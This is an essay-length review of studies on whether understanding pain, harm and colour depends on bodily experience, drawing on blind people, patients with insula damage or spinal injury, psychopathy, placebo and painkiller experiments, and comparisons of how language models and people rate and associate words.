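A 2021 study of colour by Kim, Bedny and others, described in Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, found a similar division. Blind people agreed less than sighted people about what colour particular things are. But the two groups gave the same answers when asked how likely two things of the same kind are to share a colour. Both thought that two bananas or two fire engines probably match and that two pairs of trousers may not. They also made similar judgments about novel objects, which nobody could have described to them before. Some blind participants thought polar bears were black because this would help them absorb heat. They were wrong about the fur, though the skin under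 it is black. Bedny told the National Eye Institute (2021), in *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, that talking to people conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, tested a case in which the explanation depends on what people want. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours objects are likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. Blind people expected more colours when colour would help an object serve its purpose, and explained, for instance, that colours catch a child's attention. Their estimates correlated at 0.82 with separate ratings of how useful colour is for each object, compared with 0.84 for sighted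 people.

The researchers also put the questions to a text-only version of GPT-4, now an old model. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. For the differences within each pair, its answers correlated at 0.60 with those of blind people but had no reliable correlation with those of sighted people. GPT-4 also gave a number that was far too high for scrapbooking tape. It explained its answer for the instruction manual partly with the words "Most I've seen", as a sighted person might, though this could not have been true of the model.

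### What blindness suggests about pain

Studies of blind people test perception, so they don't directly test whether understanding a concept requires inner feeling. But they show which kinds of facts people can and can't work out without the relevant experience, and facts about pain probably divide in a similar way. Someone who judged pain by the amount of bodily damage would be right about a broken leg but wrong about a paper cut or a kidney stone, in the same way that blind participants were wrong about the hippo.

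In the case of the lap belt, a learner could infer that a man who can't move will lose strength and may develop sores. It would be harder to infer how soon he would find the stillness unbearable, just as it is hard for a blind person to infer the colour of a polar bear.

Evidence from blind people, however, may overstate how much can be learned from words alone. Blind people know shapes and sizes from touch, which is why Locke thought they could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* also points out that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language, which may give them extra capacity for processing it. They may therefore learn more from words than sighted people do about things they have never seen.

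Blind people don't always use what they know about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't take colour into account when sorting them. A similar failure to use knowledge might be more serious for harm. Someone could answer correctly that restraint is distressing and still give the distress no weight when choosing between a restraining belt and an armchair.

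### A missing limb, a damaged insula and a numb leg

People born without a limb have a narrower gap in experience, since they know pain but have never felt it in that part of the body. The Kurzweil Library's *The rational aspect of empathy* summarizes a 2011 study in which Lisa Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues scanned the brains of a woman born without arms or legs and 13 typically developed women while they watched videos, some of which showed a painful injection. They concluded that regions for sensing and moving work together with regions for reasoning about other people to produce empathy. A review that Gerrans discusses found that seeing pain in a body part the viewer lacks activates only regions for emotional empathy, such as the anterior insula, and that the viewer then relies on inference to understand the pain.

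We would expect this if people fill a gap in their own experience by reasoning. But the gap is small, because a woman who has had an injection in the shoulder doesn't have to imagine a new kind of feeling to understand one in the hand. And a brain scan of one person shows which regions she used, but not how well she judged the pain.

Conversely, some neurological patients have felt pain all their lives but have lost part of the brain that responds to pain in others. Mount Sinai's *Researchers Identify Area Of The Brain That Processes Empathy* reports a study in which Xiaosi Gu and colleagues showed photographs of people in pain to three patients who had lost tissue in the anterior insula during tumour surgery. The study compared them with nine patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 14 people who had no brain damage. The three patients with damage to the anterior insula had trouble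 responding to the pain in the photographs, whether or not they were asked about it.

Danziger's patients had never felt pain, but scans showed that their insula worked, and they recognized pain in faces about as well as anyone. Gu's three patients, who had insula damage, presumably had ordinary memories of pain but still had trouble recognizing it in others. Responding to another person's pain may therefore depend more on being able to be upset by it than on having felt pain oneself. Three patients are too few to establish this, and the insula does so many things that the damage could have affected attention or emotion generally.

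Damage to the back of the insula can cause pain asymbolia, in which people say they are in pain but don't mind it. Gerrans quotes a report on six such patients, who did not pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body. Five of them didn't react to verbal threats either. The patients seemed unable to learn to protect themselves, though they must have known for decades to avoid pain. This fits the idea that past bodily experience is enough to know about pain, but that acting on the knowledge requires present feeling. But their indifference to threats suggests that they had lost more than the unpleasantness of pain.

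A spinal cord injury cuts off sensation below the injury, usually long after the person has learned what pain is. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025) showed pictures of a hand to 15 people with such injuries and 15 uninjured people. A needle touched the hand in half of the pictures, and a cotton bud touched it in the other half. Participants pressed a key to say whether each picture was painful.

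Everyone found the task easy, and average accuracy was 96%. The injured participants averaged 942 milliseconds to classify the pictures of pain, compared with 790 for the controls, but were no slower than the controls on the pictures with cotton buds. They also scored lower on an empathy questionnaire (a mean of 55, against about 68), mainly because they reported being less concerned for others and less inclined to take other people's point of view.

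All 15 people with spinal injuries also had chronic pain, so the result doesn't show that losing sensation dulls empathy. Those who had found their pain more unpleasant over the previous eight months reported less concern for others. Pain may leave people with less attention to spare, or make another person's pain seem like one more threat. Galli and colleagues had no group with spinal injuries but no pain, so they couldn't separate the effects of pain from those of lost sensation. An earlier study by Guadagni and others, which didn't take chronic pain into account, found that people with spinal injuries scored higher than controls on taking others' point of view.

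These participants could also still feel their hands, because their injuries were lower down, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people judge pain where they have lost sensation. Their accuracy does suggest that they kept the concept of pain. If being in pain generally made people more caring, the people with the worst pain should have reported the most concern, but they reported the least.

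### Feeling pain and not minding other people's

Psychopathy is a disorder involving callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. It is the reverse of pain insensitivity, because psychopaths can feel pain but show little concern when others are hurt.

In an experiment that Scientific American describes, researchers asked prison inmates to imagine painful accidents, such as a finger getting smashed in a drawer. When the inmates with the highest psychopathy scores imagined the accident happening to themselves, their brains responded normally. When they imagined it happening to someone else, there was less coordination than usual between the amygdala, which is important for fear and other emotions, and a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in empathy and moral judgment. Some results hinted at activity in regions associated with pleasure.

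Psychopaths may not feel pain exactly as other people do. *Pain Processing in a Social Context* (van Heck, Driessen and colleagues, 2017) cites a study that found a higher pain threshold in people with psychopathic tendencies. In the paper's own experiment, 55 visitors to a science festival took turns pressing a button that gave a painful electric shock, sometimes to themselves and sometimes to another visitor. Recordings of brain activity suggested that people felt more conflict when they shocked someone else. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits seemed to process and experience pain differently, but they were ordinary volunteers, and few of them are likely to have had psychopathy.

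Danziger's patients felt no pain at all, and their average empathy score was no lower than that of the controls. This makes it hard to believe that psychopaths care less about pain because they feel less of it, as defenders of embodiment could argue from psychopaths' higher pain threshold.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether psychopaths understand moral wrongs. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders about acts such as hitting someone and talking in class. Most people say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong. The psychopaths hardly made this distinction, and they seldom mentioned that an act hurt anyone when explaining why it was wrong. Sentimentalists, who think moral judgment depends on feeling, could take this as evidence that people without the feeling only know a list of rules.

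But Blair's psychopaths condemned breaking classroom rules as strongly as hitting, as someone might who wanted the staff to think they had reformed. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues made that strategy useless by telling 109 inmates in advance that only half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, then asking the inmates to pick those out. The inmates' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did. *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, a 2010 paper by Maaike Cima and colleagues, had reported that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did.

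Psychopaths' behaviour is less disputed. After release, prisoners who score high on the standard test for psychopathy commit violent crimes more often than other prisoners. This is partly circular, since the test counts a person's criminal record, but it also covers callousness and lack of remorse. Psychopaths also seem able to respond to other people's feelings when they try, though they don't do so habitually. Harma Meffert and colleagues reported in 2013 that psychopathic offenders' brains reacted less than other people's to films of hands being hurt or caressed, but that much of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the films were feeling.

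Psychopaths are therefore a human counterpart of Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents. Feeling pain and having something to lose are not enough to make a person care about others, but they may be necessary, because nobody has found a caring person who had neither. The evidence also shows that a person can apply the concept of harm without caring about others. A psychopath who picks out the harmful acts on a list applies the concept much as others do. He might correctly tell the carer that the belt harms her patient, but she shouldn't trust him to look after patients.

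### What nobody in these studies lacked

People who lack one experience can often draw on another. Danziger's patients, who could not feel pain, had known grief and fear, and people born blind can learn by touch. Trott explicitly declines to treat blind people and language models as comparable, and uses the studies of blindness only to question whether understanding visual words strictly requires sight. A language model has no other sense or feeling to draw on, so good judgment in a person who lacks one experience doesn't predict good judgment in a system that lacks them all.

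All of these people also grew up among others who corrected them. When a child who feels no pain jumps off a wall and walks away on a broken ankle, she learns from her parents' horrified faces that the injury is bad. She gets many such lessons, each tied to an actual injury. Reading about injuries would teach her some of the same facts, but no study of these patients shows how much she would have learned from reading alone.

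Most importantly, every subject was alive and could die. People who feel no pain are often in more danger than other people because they get less warning. Their good judgment can therefore be evidence that understanding these values doesn't require feeling pain, but it doesn't test whether understanding them requires being able to suffer harm or die.

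## Experiments that change what people feel

People who were born unable to feel pain have had a lifetime to find other ways of judging it. Researchers can avoid this complication by dulling ordinary volunteers' pain for an hour or so and checking whether they respond differently to other people. The volunteers still remember pain, keep what they have learned about it, and can be injured or die. These experiments therefore test whether it matters what a person feels at the moment, but not whether it matters that the person is vulnerable to injury and death.

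Suppose the carer on the ward takes a strong painkiller before she decides about the lap belt. She might still think the belt hurts her patient just as much, but be less troubled by it and slower to undo the buckle. Her feelings would then affect how strongly she responds to what she judges to be harm. Or she might no longer count six hours in the belt as harm, although she knows everything she knew before. That would suggest that feeling is part of the concept of harm.

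Experiments like these can readily show that feelings motivate people, because researchers can measure distress and helping. To establish that a feeling is part of a concept, they would have to show that changing the feeling changes which cases people apply the concept to, but most only measure how bad people think a case is. A lower estimate of someone's pain is ambiguous, because people may be using their own sensations as evidence about other people's. Someone who has just come in from the snow may overestimate how warm others find a room, but still understand "warm" as well as anyone.

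### A painkiller with nothing in it

Placebo analgesia is the relief people get from an inactive treatment because they believe it is a painkiller. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, used it to test whether reducing people's own pain also reduces their empathy for pain. Each volunteer arrived with another participant, who was secretly working for the researchers. The experiment then went as follows:

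1. The researchers gave the volunteer electric shocks on the back of the hand to find a strength that the volunteer rated 6 out of 7, meaning extremely painful but bearable.
2. A doctor gave half of the volunteers an inactive pill and described it as an expensive and highly effective painkiller. The volunteers knew that the other participant had taken nothing.
3. Fifteen minutes later, the researchers gave these volunteers shocks that they had earlier rated 3 or 4, but led them to believe that these were the shocks they had rated 6. The pill therefore seemed to work.
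4. In a brain scanner, an arrow showed who would get the next shock and whether it would hurt. Volunteers rated their own pain, the other person's pain, and how unpleasant it was for them when the other person got a shock.

The researchers analysed the results of 102 volunteers. Those who had taken the pill gave lower ratings on all three questions. The anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, which respond to one's own pain and to other people's, were also less active in both situations.

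In a second experiment, 50 volunteers went through the placebo procedure, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids, including those the body produces to relieve pain. The volunteers on naltrexone reported more pain than the others, so the drug seemed to cancel the placebo's effect. They also thought the other person was in more pain and found watching it more unpleasant. Rütgen and colleagues conclude that empathy for pain may be grounded in people's own experience of pain.

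The lower estimates of the other person's pain are the best evidence in these experiments that judging pain draws on feeling it. But only the volunteers who took the pill had felt weak shocks that they believed were strong, so they may have concluded that strong shocks weren't so bad. They should have attributed the relief to the pill, which the other person hadn't taken, but people often fail to correct fully for their own situation. The naltrexone result doesn't rule this out, because volunteers whose pain returned also got new evidence of how much the shocks hurt.

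### One numb hand

Pain has a location as well as being unpleasant. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, tested whether people judge an injured hand partly by re-creating the pain in their own corresponding hand. They rubbed an inactive gel on the right hands of 45 volunteers and called it a powerful local anaesthetic. They told the volunteers that the gel on their left hands had no active ingredient. When the volunteers then received electric shocks, they rated the pain at 3.64 on average in the right hand and 5.26 in the left, on a scale from 0 to 8.

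The volunteers then looked at pictures of other people's left and right hands in everyday accidents and in harmless versions of the same scenes. They rated the accidents as more painful than the harmless scenes by 5.42 points for right hands and 5.38 points for left hands. The data were about eight times as likely if the gel had no hand-specific effect on these ratings as if it lowered them. Brain regions that register the location of pain also responded no less to right hands than to left hands.

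The gel may have had a more general effect. Volunteers found the accidents less unpleasant to look at than an earlier group of 38 people had (4.08 against 5.05), but they rated the other person's pain about the same. This fits the idea that dulled feelings make people mind others' pain less without changing how strong they think it is. But the earlier group rated the pictures online instead of in a scanner, which could also explain the difference.

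The hand experiment gives little reason to think that people need to re-create pain in a matching part of their own body to understand someone else's. If they did, perception and movement would have a direct role in that understanding. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, did find that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, a sensory region, when people saw pictures of pain. But a change in a region's activity doesn't necessarily change anyone's judgment.

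### Squeezing a grip to spare a stranger

A patient depends on what a carer does as well as on what the carer feels. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) gave 45 volunteers a placebo painkiller and compared them with 45 who got none. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

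Each volunteer made 75 choices about a stranger who was supposedly going to get six painful shocks. For each choice, the volunteer could rest or squeeze a handgrip to spare the stranger between one and five of the shocks. Squeezing took between 30% and 70% of the volunteer's maximum force. If a volunteer chose to squeeze but didn't reach the required force, the stranger would get ten shocks. The stranger was actually working with the researchers and got none.

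The placebo group chose to help less often when a squeeze would spare the stranger a single shock, but the groups didn't differ significantly when it would spare two or more. The placebo group also squeezed very slightly less hard after choosing to help. They squeezed about as hard as the others to win money for themselves, so the pill hadn't simply made them weak or listless. If the result carries over to a hospital ward, a carer whose pain is dulled would still help a patient in agony but might not help one who is slightly uncomfortable.

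The original study's effect on empathy did not appear again, even though the placebo had reduced the volunteers' own pain and the method and number of people were close to those of the first experiment. The two groups gave similar ratings of the stranger's pain and of how unpleasant it was to witness.

In an unplanned analysis, Hartmann and colleagues found that volunteers who got more relief from the placebo tended to be less bothered by the stranger's pain, and that those who were less bothered tended to help less. Helping was unrelated to how much pain volunteers thought the stranger was in. This again suggests that feeling affects motivation more than judgment. But the correlation between being bothered and helping was weak (0.22). Volunteers also rated their own pain only after helping, so it is unclear what caused what.

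### Paracetamol and naltrexone

With a real drug, researchers don't need to persuade anyone that their pain has gone. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* (Tully and Petrinovic, 2016) discusses experiments in which students took either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol (acetaminophen) or a placebo, without being told which. The students heard loud bursts of noise and then imagined another participant hearing them. They also watched an online ball game in which two players stopped throwing the ball to a third.

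Students on paracetamol found the noise less unpleasant. They also felt less distress and concern for the person hearing it and for the excluded player, and thought both suffered less. Tully and Petrinovic point out that the drug had a moderately strong effect on students' own emotional responses but a rather small effect on how much pain they thought others felt.

In a later experiment, people read about others' pleasant experiences. Ohio University's *OHIO study* (2019) found that paracetamol reduced the pleasure and empathy readers felt, but not their judgment of how pleasant the experiences were for the people in the stories. *A Social Analgesic?*, the paper on the experiment, shows that the drug had not changed readers' general mood. The result implies that paracetamol does more than reduce pain, so its effects on empathy can't all be evidence about pain. How much it affects emotion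 in general is unclear. In *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing*, Garrison, McDonald and colleagues (2021) found that a standard dose didn't reliably alter the brain's electrical responses to emotional pictures.

If each dose slightly reduces empathy, people who often take painkillers might be less caring. In *A pill as a quick solution*, Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 940 people, mostly young adults, and found no link between how often they took painkillers and their empathy or helpfulness. People who were quicker to take a pill reported slightly less concern for others (a correlation of −0.12) and less helpfulness (−0.16), but these correlations are small and may reflect personality more than drugs. The survey included few heavy users, and participants took a painkiller about once a fortnight on average.

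The students in the paracetamol experiments weren't in pain, but most people who take painkillers are. Tully and Petrinovic argue that relief may make people in pain more responsive to others, because pain tends to reduce empathy. They cite a study in which nursing-home residents in pain became more socially engaged when they took paracetamol. A carer with a bad back might therefore be kinder to her patient after taking a tablet.

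Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to separate a drug's effects from those of people's expectations. They gave 35 volunteers naltrexone on one day and a placebo on another, and described both as substances that would improve the brain scans. Naltrexone blocks the body's own painkillers, so they predicted that it would make shocks hurt more and increase empathy. Instead, volunteers on naltrexone reported less pain from the shocks and found another person's pain less unpleasant to witness. Their estimates of that person's pain also fell, but not significantly. The drug made no clear difference to how long they could keep a hand in cold water.

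The table shows how far each rating fell, in standard deviations (a measure of how much scores normally vary). The naltrexone figures are based on how much the same people's scores varied between two days, so they can be compared with one another but not with the other rows.

| Treatment | Own pain | Unpleasantness of witnessing pain | Estimate of the other person's pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo pill, 2015 (102 people) | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
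| Placebo pill, 2022 (90 people) | 0.57, as remembered afterwards | at most 0.15, not significant | at most 0.15, not significant |
| Naltrexone, 2026 (35 people) | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21, not significant |

The naltrexone experiment was too small to establish that the drug changes how people feel about another person's pain but not how much pain they think there is, because it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.43 or more. Research on other substances is more persuasive. Braunstein and colleagues note that, with one exception, studies of alcohol, psilocybin, MDMA and LSD have found changes only in the emotional side of people's empathy, not in their assessments of what others feel.

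The placebo pill and hand experiments, the survey and the naltrexone study all come from Claus Lamm's laboratory at the University of Vienna. Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that the placebo findings still need independent replication. The paracetamol results provide some outside support, and so does *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, a Geneva study by Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017). They used hypnosis to numb volunteers' right hands, and the anterior insula and amygdala then responded less to pictures of other people's hands in pain. But the study had usable scans from only 17 volunteers, and their task was to press a button when they saw a left hand. It can't show whether the volunteers thought the people in the pictures were in less pain.

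### Turning down unfair offers

Researchers often study fairness with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, so they give up money to avoid an unfair division.

In 2012, Barnaby Dunn and colleagues examined whether bodily signals contribute to these rejections. They measured how much players' skin sweated in response to each offer and how accurately the players could sense their own heartbeat. Players who sensed their heartbeat accurately rejected more offers if their skin reacted more strongly to the offers they rejected than to the ones they accepted. Players who sensed it poorly showed no such link. The result suggests that a bodily reaction influences the choice only if the person can feel it, much as Damasio's theory of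 somatic markers would predict.

Dunn and colleagues measured bodily reactions without altering them, so something else may have caused both the reactions and the rejections. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex inspired Damasio's theory, which holds that they lack the usual bodily warnings. If those warnings drive rejections, the patients should accept unfair offers. But in 2007, Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that the patients rejected such offers more often than other people did. The damage may have made it harder for them to control their anger, but that would mean anger doesn't depend on the warnings.

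Changing what players feel can change their choices in the ultimatum game. *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments* (Xiao, Zhu and Luo, 2015) cites research in which pain made people more likely to accept offers. But accepting an offer doesn't show that a player thinks it is fair. Someone who accepts £2 out of £10 may consider the offer just as unfair as someone who rejects it, but want the £2. Bodily feeling could therefore affect how much money people will give up to resist unfairness, even if it plays no part in recognizing unfairness.

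### Judging a thief with a hand in ice water

Xiao and colleagues tested whether pain affects moral judgment. Students in China put one hand in either ice water or warm water and then read about Heinz, a character in a well-known moral dilemma. Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist charges ten times what it costs him to make the drug that might save her. Heinz can raise only half the price, so he breaks in and steals the drug. The students rated the theft on a scale from completely immoral to completely moral.

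In two experiments, with 128 and 120 students, those who had been in pain judged Heinz more leniently and described themselves as more empathic. Here causing pain seems to increase concern for others, which fits with evidence that dulling pain reduces it. The results fit less well with reports from people with spinal cord injuries, among whom those with more unpleasant chronic pain say they feel less concern. This may be because a minute or two of pain draws attention to suffering, while months of it wear people out.

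If the students were using their own pain to understand the wife's, the effect of the ice water should have depended on whether she was in pain. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave some students a version in which her illness was fatal but painless. The ice water's effect on students' judgments did not differ significantly between the two versions. This suggests that pain made students more sympathetic in general, rather than helping them understand her condition. But the comparison may be weaker than it looks, because in the painless version as printed, Heinz still tells the druggist that she is in great pain.

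The students in pain judged Heinz's theft more leniently, but that doesn't necessarily mean they understood harm better. The theft also harms the druggist, and they may have given his loss too little weight. The experiments didn't ask whether the theft harmed him, so the students may have agreed about who was harmed and disagreed only about whether Heinz had a good enough excuse.

### A bad taste and a moral judgment

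Experiments with disgust came closest to testing whether a feeling can make an innocent act seem wrong. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word. When the word appeared in a story about a student who chose interesting topics for discussions, some readers thought he was doing something wrong, though they couldn't say what. But on average, readers still rated his behaviour near the "not at all wrong" end of the scale. If the feeling were part of the concept of wrongness, we would expect disgust to reliably change which acts people call wrong.

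Later experiments mostly tested whether disgust makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues exposed people to a foul smell, a filthy desk or a disgusting film, or asked them to remember something disgusting. They reported harsher judgments, mainly among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 students a bitter, sweet or neutral drink. Those given the bitter drink judged acts such as shoplifting more severely.

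Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the results of 50 such studies in 2015. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect vanished. Schnall and colleagues objected that an average can hide an effect in people who are attentive to their bodies. David Johnson and colleagues then repeated one of the 2008 experiments with much larger samples and found no sign that disgust made judgments harsher, even among those people. In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported that 11 research teams had repeated the experiment with the bitter drink. The teams tested 1,137 participants, about 20 times as many as in the original, and couldn't reproduce its effect.

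These failures weaken the disgust experiments as evidence that moral judgment depends on the body. They count less against Prinz's own theory, in which the emotions behind a moral judgment are about the act being judged, because a bitter taste isn't about the shoplifter or the theft. A better test would remove people's anger at the shoplifter and see whether they still thought the theft was wrong, but no known drink or pill removes only that anger.

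## Comparing word meanings in people and language models

A language model has never had the feelings that these experiments dull or provoke, so comparing its concepts with people's is one way to find out how much a learner misses without those feelings. Researchers usually give people and models the same task for each word and measure how closely their answers match.

### Rating and listing

In a rating task, people score a word on a scale the researcher supplies. They might rate from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience "thunder" by hearing, or from 1 to 7 how much they relate "betrayal" to emotion. In a listing task, people get only the word and write down whatever it brings to mind, such as "friend, knife, anger, Judas" for "betrayal".

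The two methods can disagree because a rating only requires people to recognize a connection, while a list requires them to think of it unprompted. Someone who writes "coffin, church, black, flowers" for "funeral" lists no feelings but would surely rate funerals as emotional. The difference could matter on a hospital ward, where a carer may agree, when asked, that a lap belt is humiliating but never think of humiliation while fastening one.

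With either method, researchers usually correlate a model's answers with people's average answers across many words. Since people also differ in their answers, researchers compare the result with a human ceiling, the correlation they would expect between the average answers of two separate panels of people.

### From good and bad to arms and legs

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two published collections, the Glasgow norms and the Lancaster norms. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how good or bad, how exciting and how easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience words through six senses, including interoception, and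 through actions with five parts of the body.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google. These models are now several generations old, and the OpenAI ratings date from May and June 2023. When asked about the senses and movement, the models responded that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each concept. The models were therefore reporting on people's experience.

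The table shows how often a model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with one another. Each comparison covers one model on one scale.

| Kind of feature | Examples | GPT-4 | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | good or bad, exciting or calm | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | touch, taste, interoception | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | hand and arm, foot and leg | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

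The models' ratings matched people's most closely on how good or bad a word is. The correlation was 0.93 for GPT-4 and 0.90 for GPT-3.5, which learned from text without images. A model can therefore learn from text which words people consider good or bad, although a simple count of neighbouring words could easily miss this. GPT-4's correlation for hand and arm actions was lower, at 0.66.

Interoception is the sense most relevant to harm, and the models differed widely in how closely they agreed with people about it. GPT-4 agreed with individual people only 0.11 standard deviations less than people agreed with one another, but the other models fell short by 1.84 to 4.06. A lack of inner feeling can't explain this difference, because GPT-4 had no more inner feeling than the others.

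Ratings on one scale at a time may not show how concepts relate to one another. "Pasta" and "roses" both score high on smell, but pasta is more like noodles than roses when taste and appearance are also considered. Xu and colleagues therefore also combined all the scales of each kind and compared which words were close together in people's ratings and in the models' ratings. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was slightly lower on sensory features than on non-sensorimotor ones, and much lower on motor features. For the Google models, agreement was much lower on sensory features than on non-sensorimotor ones, but no lower on motor features than on sensory ones.

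The researchers suggest that the models may have trouble with movement because people seldom describe it in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, more or better descriptions should help, so the result doesn't by itself show that a body is necessary.

### Models trained with images

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 learned from text alone. If training on images caused the newer models' improvement, they should have improved most on features closely tied to sight. People's ratings of how easy a word is to imagine correlate at 0.69 with their ratings of how strongly they experience it by sight, while their taste ratings are almost uncorrelated with sight (0.01).

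The models improved more on features that were more closely tied to sight. The strength of that tie accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. The models also improved on touch, perhaps because people can often see what something would feel like.

But the companies disclose little about how they trained these models, and training on images is not the only difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On taste, GPT-4 agreed with individual people almost as well as they agreed with one another, while GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations short. Images are very unlikely to explain that whole gap. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. The comparison therefore suggests that images help, but not that a model needs them.

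### What comes to mind

Newer models are much closer to people when they rate words than when they list what they associate with them. In "The Grounding Gap", published in May 2026, Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer had already collected people's answers to the original German words for *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts* (2018).

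A language model sorted the new answers into four kinds. In the example from the instructions, someone given "sympathy" writes "hug" (sensorimotor), "friends" (social), "joy" (an inner state or emotion) and "sun" (a verbal association). For each noun, the researchers calculated the share of answers of each kind. They then correlated the models' shares with people's across all the nouns and averaged the four correlations.

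The best model reached about 0.37, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. Models listed more verbal associations than people did, and fewer feelings and inner states. They mentioned sensory and social properties about as often as people did, but often for different nouns.

In a separate test, the same models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales. Each scale measured how strongly the model related the word to one concept, such as human emotion, morality, colour or time. For some of the models, the table gives the correlations between their ratings and people's. The column for inner and social scales includes emotion, morality and thought.

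| Model | Listing, all kinds | Listing, feelings and inner states | Rating, all scales | Rating, senses | Rating, inner and social scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
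| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Larger models were no better at listing. Gemma 3 27B has almost seven times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as Gemma 3 4B, but its lists were less like people's. It did far better than the smaller model on ratings, mainly because it had learned which words relate to colour, taste and the other senses. Size made much less difference on the inner and social scales, where even the smallest models did fairly well. Size didn't reliably help with movement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12 on that scale.

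Chlapanis and colleagues put the human ceiling for ratings at about 0.89 in their main text, which would leave even the best model, at 0.76, somewhat short. In an appendix, they calculate an average ceiling of about 0.78 and describe the strongest models as essentially at the human level. With either ceiling, the models are much closer to people when they rate words than when they list properties.

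In a second listing experiment, models gave five clues to help a partner guess a word. The best model scored about 0.36 on 236 abstract words, against a human ceiling of 0.91, so translation from German is unlikely to have caused the low scores in the first experiment. The researchers conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, because the models did better on concrete nouns. But the best score on those was only 0.53, also far below the human ceiling, so the models' lists seem to differ from people's more generally.

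### Words about harm and morality

"The Grounding Gap" uses justice as its first example of an abstract concept, but its published results are averages over all the nouns, with no separate figures for justice, fairness or harm. The results also combine the morality scale with others, so they don't show how well models judge which words relate to morality. Xu and colleagues chart people's and models' ratings of "justice", but one word can't show whether value concepts differ from other abstract ones.

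Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, chose 25 concepts for their moral and social importance, including several about violence and harm, discrimination and mental health. For each concept, Durstewitz asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 20 times for the first three words that came to mind, and compared its answers with those of people in a large online study. A separate language model turned each set of three words into a vector, so that similar answers lay close together.

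For 22 of the 25 concepts, the model's answers were on average closer to a given person's than people's answers were to one another. They were further away only for suicide. An answer near the average can be this close without reflecting better than human understanding. If one person's answer is at 0 on a line and another's is at 10, they are 10 apart, but an answer at 5 is only 5 from each. The distances between people's answers also varied about 3.4 times as much as the distances between the model's own answers. Durstewitz suggests that training on people's preferences may have pulled the model towards the average.

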